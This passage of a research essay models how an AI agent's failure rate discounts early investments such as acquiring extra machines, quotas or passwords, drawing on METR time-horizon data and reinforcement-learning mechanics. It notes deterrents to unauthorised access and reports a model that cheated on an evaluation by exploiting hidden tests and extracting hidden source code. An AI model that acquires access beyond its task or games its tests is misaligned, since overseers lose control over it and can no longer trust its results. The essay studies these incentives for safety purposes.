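Khanal and colleagues collected data on 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks, and found that the effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. In software engineering, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Their measure of variance compares success rates across tasks, so it can't show whether errors are correlated from one step to the next.

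### Noticing and repairing mistakes

A mistake reduces the value of an early investment less if the agent can recover from it. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs with an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5 percent, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their mistake only about one time in seven. Most failed runs ended with no sign of trouble, and in 84 percent of failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct.

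Recovery depended more on feedback from the environment than on the agent's own awareness. In software repair, agents overlooked the mistake when reasoning 76 percent of the time, but they solved the task 72 percent of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues regard the recovery figures as indicative because they come from smaller samples than the other results.

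A rough calculation suggests how much this difference matters. With a 3 percent chance of a first mistake at each step, 57 percent of 28-step software runs would contain one. If every mistake were fatal, a benefit at the end of the run would need a return of 2.3. If agents recover in 72 percent of those runs, the required return falls to 1.2. For an average terminal run of 33 steps, recovery lowers it from 6.0 to only 3.1. (This leaves out runs that failed without a single decisive mistake, which made up about 43 percent of failures.)

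In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the mistake typically occurred 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs. None of the responses fully removed the error, and the agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

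Wang and colleagues also offer a simple model of recovery. A run is either clean, contaminated by a mistake, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. A contaminated run may also become clean again, with a probability that Wang and colleagues vary. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. When the chance of recovery rises from 0 to 25 percent per step, the chance that the run has not failed after 100 steps rises from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

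The table extends the model to early investment, assuming that the agent can use the benefit only if the run is clean when the benefit arrives.

| Chance of recovery per step | Share of mistakes repaired before they cause failure | Required return, benefit after 50 steps | Required return, benefit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.6 | 21 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 83% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

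The agent makes a mistake at 3 percent of clean steps in every row. In the last row, only one mistake in six leads to failure, so the hazard is about 0.5 percent per step. If the agent or its environment gets better at catching mistakes, the agent can therefore gain a strong incentive to invest early, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

### When in a run to invest

Three hypothetical agents each have a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step run. The first has a 1 percent chance of failing at each step it reaches. The second has a 0.5 percent chance per step in the first half of the run and a 1.5 percent chance in the second half, and the third has these rates in the opposite order. The table gives the return each agent requires on investments with a fixed upfront cost.

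| Hazard during the run | Invest at start, benefit at step 25 | Invest at start, benefit at step 50 | Invest at start, benefit at step 75 | Invest at step 50, benefit at step 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| Constant | 1.29 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Falling | 1.46 | 2.13 | 2.41 | 1.13 |

For an investment made at the start with a benefit at the end, the required return is 2.7 for all three agents. When the hazard rises during the run, most of the discount falls on late benefits. An agent facing this hazard can justify a modest investment that delivers its benefit by step 50, but each further delay raises the required return steeply. It therefore has more reason to acquire resources at the start and use them soon.

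A falling hazard gives the agent a reason to wait before investing. If the benefit will arrive at step 75 either way, waiting until step 50 lowers the required return from 2.41 to 1.13. By then the agent has survived the most dangerous part of the run, and it avoids investing in runs that fail early. Waiting helps much less under a rising hazard, where it lowers the required return from 1.87 to 1.46. If waiting would also delay the benefit, the agent has to weigh that loss against the lower required return.

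When mistakes lead to more mistakes, the best time to invest depends on what has already happened in the run. At the software-repair rates, an agent has a 74 percent chance of taking the next ten steps without a mistake if its last step was correct, and a 45 percent chance if that step was wrong. If any new mistake would destroy the benefit, the required return is 1.4 after a correct step and 2.2 after a wrong one. An agent would therefore benefit from checking its work before it invests.

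Timing matters much less if the agent recovers reliably. Suppose the three agents make mistakes at rates equal to their hazards and repair five out of six before any harm is done. For an investment made at the start with a benefit at step 75, the required returns fall from 1.87–2.41 to 1.11–1.16.

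## How rising 50 and 80 percent horizons change the required return

The required return on an investment depends on how reliable the agent is at the time, and leading agents have improved quickly. METR's latest measurements, of public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research, appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its earlier suite, and others that were more open-ended.

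Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The calculations below assume that the working week is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, since "can finish" doesn't specify a success rate.

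### Growth since 2025

METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow depend on the period and the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The previous task suite gave 165 and 109 days for the two later periods. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones, including a 55 percent rise for GPT-5.

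*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that the slowdown hadn't happened yet. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. That forecast already looked much too low by March, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

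The table gives METR's figures for four models. The earlier estimates for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which collected them when GPT-5 came out. The later estimates use METR's larger suite, and the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate comes from Cotra.

| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon, earlier estimate | 80% horizon, earlier estimate | Ratio | 50% horizon, later estimate (interval) |
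|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 | about 12 h (5 h 18 min to 66 h) |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, the same day it added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests this model had reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

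### Whether the two horizons have moved apart

In the table, the 50 percent horizon grows about fifteenfold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80 percent horizon grows about fourfold. If this difference is real, agents have improved much more at completing long tasks about half the time than at completing shorter tasks reliably.

In METR's figures from February 2026, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon fell before it rose. Among older models, GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 37 seconds, a ratio of about six, and Claude 3 Opus had a ratio of about eight. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar.

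Part of the widening came from a fitting error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR mistakenly fitted its log-logistic curve with an added penalty until 3 March 2026. Such penalties usually pull the curve's slope, β, towards zero, which flattens the curve and moves the horizons apart. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is 4^(1/β), so a slope of 1 gives a ratio of 4 and a slope of 0.5 gives 16. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's ratio from 14 to 10 or 11, with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour.

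Much of the rest could come from a handful of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The 50 percent horizon therefore depends on a few long tasks, most of whose lengths are estimates. The 80 percent horizon depends on a few failures on easy tasks. When Barry left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio dropped to roughly four, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

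Statistical evidence also gives reason to doubt that the gap differs much between models. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed Barry's finding that one slope for all models predicts held-out results better than separate slopes. In their analysis, this was true on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so its better predictions suggest that many of the apparent differences are noise. A real change in one or two of the newest models would have little effect on an average over 26, so these results can't rule it out.

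Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, but this doesn't explain why the gap between the two horizons widened. It would widen the gap for a model whose 80 percent horizon falls in that range, as GPT-5's does. Both of Claude Opus 4.6's horizons are longer than 30 minutes, so its gap should have been narrower than GPT-5's.

### Required returns for an eight-hour task

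Suppose an agent starts a task that would take a human expert eight hours. At the start, it can make an investment with a fixed cost that yields a benefit at the end only if the agent completes the task. The required return is one divided by the agent's success rate on tasks of that length. If the hazard is constant and the 50 percent horizon is *h* hours, the required return is 2^(8/*h*). On the log-logistic curve, it is 1 + (8/*h*)^β.

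| 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Months after the 2-hour horizon, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 16 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4 h | 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 8 h | 2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 16 h | 1.41 | 1.57 | 10.8 |
| 32 h | 1.19 | 1.33 | 14.4 |
| 64 h | 1.09 | 1.19 | 18 |

The log-logistic curve gives the lower required return when the horizon is under eight hours, because it allows for some eight-hour tasks being easy. It gives the higher required return when the horizon is longer, because it also allows for some eight-hour tasks still being hard.

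The two curves also differ in how quickly the incentive to invest appears. Under a constant hazard, each doubling of the horizon replaces the required return with its square root, so the first doublings lower it sharply. On the log-logistic curve, each doubling multiplies the amount by which the required return exceeds 1 by about 0.57. The measurements fit something like the log-logistic curve better, so the incentive has probably grown more gradually than the simple step-by-step model implies.

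The log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 gives a required return of about 6.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.9 for GPT-5 (using its later estimate) and 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need a return of about 1.3.

These values are rough. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to required returns from 2.4 down to 1.2. The extra machines in the earlier example returned 1.5 times the time they took to acquire, which is within that range, so we can't tell from the data whether Claude Opus 4.6 should have acquired them for an eight-hour task.

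Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This would lower Claude Opus 4.6's required return from 1.7 to between 1.5 and 1.6. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

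Growth rates are much less sensitive, since an error that stretches every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of growth at the current pace, so it would affect when a given investment becomes worthwhile far more than whether it eventually does. The estimated growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This possibility has not been tested.

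### What the 80 percent horizon adds

Each published horizon gives the required return at one task length. The required return is 2 for a task as long as the 50 percent horizon and 1.25 for a task as long as the 80 percent horizon. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can still need different returns on shorter tasks. Suppose both have a 50 percent horizon of 32 hours, but the first has an 80 percent horizon of eight hours and the second has an 80 percent horizon of two hours. On an eight-hour task, the first agent needs a return of 1.25 and the second needs 1.5.

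The two horizons also show how long a task can be before a particular investment stops being worthwhile. The extra machines, for example, are worthwhile only if the agent has at least a two-thirds chance of reaching the benefit. On METR's curve, the task length at which an agent succeeds two thirds of the time is the geometric mean of the two horizons (the square root of their product). The earlier estimates give a length of 30 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 58 minutes for GPT-5 and just under four hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

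How much the incentive has grown therefore depends on how profitable the investment is. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the longest task that justifies an investment grew about fifteenfold for a return of 2, eightfold for a return of 1.5, and fourfold for a return of 1.25. If the gap between the horizons has really widened, agents have gained more reason to make long bets with large payoffs than routine investments with small ones.

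The uncertainty about the gap matters most for tasks far from the 50 percent horizon. With Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizons, the required return is 1.8 for an eight-hour task and about 4 for an 80-hour task. Barry's version without failures on easy tasks gives 1.9 for the eight-hour task and about 9, roughly twice as much, for the 80-hour task.

### Tasks of a fixed length

If people keep giving agents tasks of the same length, a few doublings of the horizon remove most of the implicit discount. On the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, an agent whose 50 percent horizon is a quarter of the task's length discounts a benefit that arrives at the end of the task by 75 percent. The discount falls to 50 percent when the horizon equals the task's length, 25 percent when the horizon is four times that length, and 10 percent when it is sixteen times that length.

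For an eight-hour task, going from 75 to 25 percent requires the horizon to rise from two hours to 32. That increase is four doublings, which would take about 14 months at the latest reported pace and 26 months at METR's average pace since 2019.

After that, a longer horizon makes only low-margin investments newly worthwhile. On an eight-hour task, an investment that returns 1.5 times what the agent puts in becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about 19 hours, but one that returns 1.1 times doesn't until about 142 hours. (With a constant hazard, these figures are 14 and 58 hours.) On tasks like METR's that take a person a day, the unreliability of an agent with a 40-hour horizon would rule out only investments that return less than about 1.3 times what it puts in. If such an agent still passes up investments with higher returns, something other than the risk of failing partway must explain it.

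### Tasks that grow with the horizon

People may instead give agents longer tasks as the agents improve. On METR's curve with a fixed slope, the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so if both double, the required return stays the same. A user who always assigns the longest tasks that an agent completes 80 percent of the time would have given GPT-5 25-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about an hour. The required return for a benefit that comes at the end of the task would have been 1.25 for both agents.

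The investment and its expected gain would still grow with the length of the task. Suppose an investment costs a tenth of the task's value and returns twice that if the agent succeeds. With an 80 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 6 percent of the task's value. That is worth less than four minutes of human work on a one-hour task and almost two and a half hours on a 40-hour task. The expected return relative to cost is the same for both tasks, but the agent would acquire 40 times as many resources on the longer one.

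Some resources, such as a quota or a password, take about as long to acquire for a week's work as for a day's. Suppose extra machines take an hour to acquire and save a tenth of the task's length. On an eight-hour task they save 48 minutes, a return of 0.8, so acquiring them isn't worthwhile even for a perfectly reliable agent. On a 40-hour task they save four hours, a return of 4, which is worthwhile for any agent with more than a 25 percent chance of reaching the benefit. In this example, longer tasks create the incentive by raising the available return, while the required return stays the same.

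A fixed penalty meant to deter an agent from taking unauthorised access also becomes small relative to the benefit as tasks grow, unless whoever sets the penalty raises it to match.

Company reports describe a situation between fixed and growing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use agents, finds that agents handle increasingly complex tasks and succeed at them more often. More complex tasks aren't necessarily longer, but OpenAI also believes its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If success rates have risen even as the work has become harder, the required return on a typical task has fallen and the amounts at stake have grown.

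A failed 40-hour task wastes more computing time than a failed one-hour task and leaves more work for a person to check, so users may demand higher success rates before they assign the longest tasks. The required return would then be lower on long tasks than on short ones.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

All these required returns come from self-contained tasks that software can score, and agents do worse on ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. An investment that yields its return at the end of such a task needs a return of about 2.2. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need only about 1.1 on a self-contained, software-scored task of three hours. Its predicted success rate would not fall to 46 percent until such tasks took about 49 hours.

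Success rates also differ by type of work within the same company. Agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of trained models), so the required returns are 1.3 and 4. An agent could therefore have good reason to invest early when monitoring a training run but not when writing inference code.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is far larger at 80 percent reliability. Using models' scores on a general index of AI capability, Naam estimates a leading 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure in Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from METR's earlier chart, so an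 error in it would directly change the ratios.

An 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes is hard to reconcile with 46 percent success on tasks of two to four hours. If both figures described the same agents, the success curve would be very flat, with a slope of about 0.6. Tasks that agents can't do, however short they are, would help explain this, and Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to succeed 80 percent of the time overall, which makes its 80 percent horizon much shorter. The 12-minute horizon would then be a poor measure of the agent's chance of failing partway through a task that it can do.

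Agents also fall short on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. A run that falls short of that standard can still succeed if the user accepts mediocre work, so acquiring resources early can still be worthwhile.

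METR's way of timing tasks makes the difference larger. The people it timed had little prior knowledge of each task, and METR thinks they probably took longer than an expert would. If a task takes eight hours for an employee who knows the project and 16 for a newcomer, it would count as a 16-hour task on METR's measure. An agent with a 32-hour horizon would then need a return of 1.57 on it instead of 1.33.

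### Completing the task and keeping the asset

The figures above apply to benefits that arrive at the end of a task. Because horizons measure whole tasks in human time, they can't be converted directly into the required return for a benefit that arrives earlier.

An agent may also complete its task without benefiting from the investment, either because it never needs the extra machines or because it loses them before they become useful. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of completing the task and, independently, a 70 percent chance of still having access to the machines when they become useful. The chance of both is 56 percent, so the required return is 1.8 instead of 1.25. Even an agent that never failed at the task would need a return of 1.43, because it would still have a 30 percent chance of losing the machines. Supervisors who quickly revoke unneeded access can therefore keep the required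 return higher as horizons grow.

Cheating is a different problem for the measured success rate. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports more detected cheating by this model than by any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

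An agent's incentive to invest depends on its chance of receiving the reward. If the scoring software in training accepts a solution that METR would reject, the agent's survival probability during training is higher than one would estimate from METR's success rate, and its required return is lower. Counting all detected cheating as failure would then understate the agent's incentive to acquire information about the tests early.

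## How reinforcement learning passes failure rates into behaviour

An agent can act as if it discounts later benefits without estimating its chance of failing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on how its own runs turn out, and those runs include its mistakes. If an agent keeps putting effort into things it then fails to use, and that effort lowers its score, training makes it do this less often.

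### Training on the agent's own runs

Training is *on-policy* when the runs that update a model come from its current version. The update depends on the *advantage* of each action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average reward the agent gets if it takes the action and then follows its current policy, minus the average reward it gets if it follows its current policy from the same point. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The failure rate affects the advantage because the reward depends on the rest of the run, which the agent has to complete with its current abilities.

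In the earlier example, investing has a fixed cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5 on success, so it breaks even at a 60 percent success rate. For an agent that succeeds with probability *S*, investing changes the average reward by 0.5*S* − 0.3. If the agent currently invests in a fraction *x* of its runs, the advantage of investing is (1 − *x*)(0.5*S* − 0.3). The table uses *x* = 0.1.

| Success rate in training | Average reward without investing | Average reward with investing | Advantage of investing |
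|---|---|---|---|
| 36.6% | 0.366 | 0.249 | −0.105 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.045 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.045 |
| 90.5% | 0.905 | 1.057 | +0.137 |

Training therefore discourages the investment until the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, and encourages it after that. The rewards don't change, and the agent doesn't need an estimate of its own success rate.

### Cliff walking

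Some reinforcement learning methods leave some of the agent's own errors out of their calculations. The cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the difference this makes. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Every ordinary move loses the agent 1 point. Stepping into the cliff loses it 100 points and returns it to the start. The agent takes the action it rates best 90 percent of the time and a random action 10 percent of the time, so that it keeps exploring.

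Two methods, SARSA and Q-learning, both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move to a new state *s*′ with reward *r*, they shift the estimate towards a target:

- SARSA uses *r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next.
- Q-learning uses *r* plus the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*) of any action available in *s*′.

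Since *a*′ is sometimes a random move, the agent's exploratory mistakes lower SARSA's estimates. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action at every later step, even though it won't always do so.

Q-learning learns the shortest route, which takes 13 moves and runs right beside the cliff. A random move there has a one in four chance of going over the edge, so the agent falls on a little over a fifth of its crossings. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During training it scores about −25 per run, while Q-learning scores about −50, although Q-learning's route is better for an agent that never makes random moves. If the share of random moves gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the short route. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section, gives a similar example in which a robot's best route near the top of a flight of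 stairs can be dangerous while it is still exploring.

Suppose that an agent's 1 percent chance of a ruinous error at each step came entirely from exploration. On a 100-step task, SARSA would estimate the value of the fixed-cost investment as 0.12 lower than that of not investing, because the agent finishes only 36.6 percent of its runs. Q-learning would estimate it as 0.2 higher, as if the agent always finished. The SARSA agent would start to invest as its exploration declined, as the argument from unreliability predicts. Errors caused by a lack of ability would lower both estimates, since they happen even when the agent takes the best action available.

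Language models mostly learn much as SARSA does in this respect. A model samples each token from its own probability distribution, and the reward reflects whatever mistakes follow. The match isn't perfect. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model's weights can change partway through a run, so some steps come from a slightly older version, though Cursor tries to keep the gap small.

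### Comparing runs of the same task

According to *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard way to train agents on long tasks is to run the agent several times on each task, score only the outcomes, and compare the runs. In the most common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight runs succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.29 and each failure gets −0.77.

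Every step in a run receives the same number. An early investment gets 1.29 in a successful run and −0.77 in a failed one, whether or not it helped. Over many groups, helpful investments appear more often in successful runs, so training gradually makes the agent more likely to choose them.

When the score depends only on success, training makes an agent more likely to invest only if investing raises the success rate. The implicit discount therefore cancels out, as it did in the example of the agent that spent ten steps to save twenty.

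If the score does include a fixed cost, dividing by the standard deviation can change the point at which training starts to favour the investment. Suppose two runs in a group of eight make the fixed-cost investment. On a task the agent always fails, those two score −0.3 and the rest score 0, so the investing runs get an advantage of −1.73. On a task it always completes, they score 1.2 and the rest score 1, so their advantage is 1.73. Investing loses 0.3 in the first case and gains 0.2 in the second, but the two updates are equally strong. If all tasks were of these two kinds and the agent couldn't tell them apart, training would favour investing once the agent completed more than 50 percent of tasks, rather than more than 60 percent. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many tasks near an agent's horizon are close to one kind or the other. Cursor leaves out the division because it greatly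 exaggerates small differences in behaviour between runs that are equally correct.

### Discounts, length penalties and turn limits

Developers could add an explicit discount to the implicit one, but few do. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a model's output always ends, so the total reward stays finite without discounting. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM* that applying GRPO, a group-comparison method, to a run of many turns effectively fixes the factor at 1 because it treats the whole run as a single action.

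There are exceptions that use an explicit discount. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), each step of a correct run earns the final reward multiplied by a discount factor once for each remaining step. *IterResearch* (2025) uses a similar rule with a factor of 0.995, so the third step earns 0.99 in a five-step run and 0.918 in a twenty-step run. Because the reward comes only at the end, such a rule penalises extra steps, not the wait between an investment and its benefit. Ten extra steps reduce the credit for an early action by 5 percent at a factor of 0.995 and by 40 percent at 0.95. The rule therefore favours investments that shorten the run. Unlike the implicit discount, this one doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more reliable.

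Several experiments show that behaviour responds to explicit discounts. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower". Lower discount factors led it towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 guesses. *Learning to Explore* (2026) used a training objective that rewards exploration as well as success. Its agents took fewer steps before committing to a decision when the discount factor was lower, and explored too much when it was close to 1. Gathering information first is a kind of early investment, so this result is fairly direct evidence that a discount in training can suppress early investment.

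A discount can also suppress steps that the agent needs. Ma and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on tasks that involve several apps. With a factor of 0.95 instead of 1, success rates were about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points lower, and the loss grew with the size of the model. On the hardest tasks, the medium-sized agent's runs shrank from 31 turns to 24 on average, and its success rate fell from 19 to 10 percent. (On mathematics problems, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that mild discounting shortens answers at no cost in accuracy, though stronger discounting can reduce it.)

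Length penalties also discourage long runs, and their effect on early investment depends on whether they apply to failed runs. Cursor subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty depends only on length, so steps spent on an investment add to it whether or not the run succeeds, which deters unreliable agents first. Each further unit of length adds less to the penalty than the one before, so this deterrent is weaker in long runs. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to successful runs. Investment steps then add no penalty when the run fails, so the agent's reliability again cancels out of the decision to invest.

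Turn limits are also common. Ma and colleagues stop runs after 50 turns in their main environment. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows coding agents 60 turns in training but 150 in evaluation. An investment that brings no benefit until turn 80 could never increase reward in that training, however reliable the agent was, but it could be worthwhile in evaluation. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the limits range from 10 to 70 turns and the prompt states how many remain, so the agent could learn to invest only when enough turns are left.

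Limits on tokens and turns also lower the success rate that training responds to. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of a coding agent's training runs hit one of these limits and earned no reward, although about 24 percent of those runs (roughly 5 percent of all runs) had already fixed the problem. The developers responded by automatically submitting the unfinished work and giving it reduced credit if it passed. Such a change raises the agent's chance of a reward, and therefore the value of an investment of fixed size, without making the agent more capable.

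### When the signal is too weak to learn from

An agent may fail to learn a worthwhile investment simply because the benefit is hard to see among noisy outcomes. This can look like discounting, but the cause is different. Ten steps spent to save twenty raise the success rate of an agent that is 99 percent reliable per step from 0.366 to 0.405. To detect that rise with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of finding the effect if it exists) at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experimenter would need roughly 2,500 runs of each option. The number comes from the standard formula

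*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The table applies the same method to the other investments on the 100-step task, with the variance of the reward in place of *p*(1 − *p*) for the fixed-cost case.

| Investment | Runs per option at 99% per step | Runs per option at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps to save twenty | 2,500 | 15,600 |
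| Ten steps to halve the later error rate | 115 | 810 |
| Fixed cost of 0.3 for a benefit of 0.5 | 430 (to detect a loss) | 95 (to detect a gain) |

The number of runs needed to detect a saving is a useful guide to how much luck is involved in learning, even though reinforcement learning doesn't involve significance tests and a small average push can add up over many noisy updates. Ma and colleagues used eight runs on each of 25 tasks for 50 updates, or 10,000 runs. If agents invested in half of them, that would be enough to detect the saving in steps for a 99 percent reliable agent but not for a 99.9 percent reliable one. The more reliable agent would have more trouble learning to make the investment, even though it is worthwhile for both.

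The signal is weaker still for an action the agent seldom takes. An agent that invests in one run in a thousand would invest only about ten times in 10,000 runs. Suppose training made a fixed-cost investment that rare while the agent succeeded less than 60 percent of the time. Once its success rate passed 60 percent, the advantage of investing would turn positive, but the agent would have few chances to learn this. It could then keep avoiding the investment long after it had become worthwhile.

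Group comparison loses information when the success rate is very low or very high, because a group in which every run gets the same reward produces no update. At a 1 percent success rate, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success. At 36.6 percent, fewer than 3 percent of groups contain no success, but at 90.5 percent, nearly half contain no failure.

The method that Ma and colleagues propose recovers some of this information by rerunning the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewarding the agent for each additional check that passes. Among groups in which every run failed, 55 percent for the smallest model and 39 percent for the medium-sized one contained measurable differences in progress. A tool that helps the agent pass a check at turn 20 now earns some credit even if the agent fails at turn 40. This strengthens the signal. It also reduces the implicit discount,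 because the agent has to survive only 20 turns to get part of the benefit.

### Short horizons and inaccurate models

An unreliable model of the environment can also favour short-term behaviour in an agent that uses it to plan. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate how their environment works from limited data and then choose the best plan under that estimate. They found that such an agent often does better if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to judge its results.

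The explanation is overfitting, in which a method fits chance features of a small data set as if they were real patterns. With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the best immediate reward, so errors in its predictions about the future don't affect its choice. As the factor rises, the choice depends on longer chains of predicted events. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the rewards are known, the set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks as the factor rises. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the set generally grows from a single policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones, so an agent with little data can easily pick the wrong one.

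They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions, and their performance was scored using a discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average. A second experiment used a planner that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

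An agent could therefore have good reason to pass up long-term investments even if it never failed at its task, because it can't predict well enough which of them will turn out to be worthwhile. This restraint would also weaken as its predictions became more accurate. The experiments used small artificial problems, and the results may differ for planning with language models.

### Habits that don't track the payoff

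The calculations so far assume that training reinforces or discourages each investment separately. Training might instead produce a general habit of acquiring useful things, which the agent would follow whether or not a particular task rewarded it. The agent's failure rate on that task would then be a poor predictor of its behaviour there.

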